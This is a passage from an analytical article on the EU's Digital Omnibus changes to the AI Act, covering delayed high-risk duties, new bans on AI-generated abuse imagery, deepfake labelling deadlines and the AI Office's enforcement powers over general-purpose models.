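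In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the European Commission replied that the changes made the Act easier to apply while keeping its benefits for society, safety and fundamental rights. In November it had argued that the omnibus would not affect fundamental rights because it changed neither which systems the Act covers nor what the Act requires of them.

That argument omits the delay, which makes people affected by high-risk systems wait longer for the Act's protection. It also applies less well to the final law than to the proposal, because legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component and removed machinery from the Act's direct scope.

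But the critics' broader charge is overstated, because most of the requirements for high-risk systems remain and legislators restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. Providers that consider their system harmless must still register it if it serves one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, though they have to provide less information. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the Commission had wanted to replace with encouragement from governments.

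Legislators also added bans that were not in the proposal. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems for creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. In a press release republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, presented the bans as evidence that simplification and protection could go together. Belgium made the bans a condition of its support.

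Belgium still regretted the grace period for marking AI-generated content because it thought the delay exposed people to deepfakes for longer. Poland had opposed any extension. Legislators shortened the period from six months to four, so providers of existing systems also had to comply from 2 December 2026.

The complaint about Big Tech is only partly right. American sellers of high-risk systems get more time to comply, but large developers that build systems on their own models now face a supervisor in Brussels that can inspect their premises and fine them.

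### General-purpose models since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can now demand documents and information from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act, which retains these powers.

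Companies that build on another firm's model also have a right to complain to the AI Office if they believe the developer is breaking the rules. A German manufacturer that cannot get the documentation it needs therefore no longer has to rely on its contract alone. A complaint will not always help, because developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

How effectively the AI Office can use its powers depends partly on its staffing. The Act requires that the office have adequate resources, but makes this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of posts. The omnibus also gave the office more AI systems to supervise just as its enforcement work on models began.

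As of early December 2026, the federal government is not known to have asked to suspend or postpone the general-purpose duties. Its October 2025 request on systemic risk remains unmet. The next decisions of interest to German industry concern high-risk products: the delegated acts for machinery and for the products left in Section A, and the Commission's separate proposal to revise the medical device rules.
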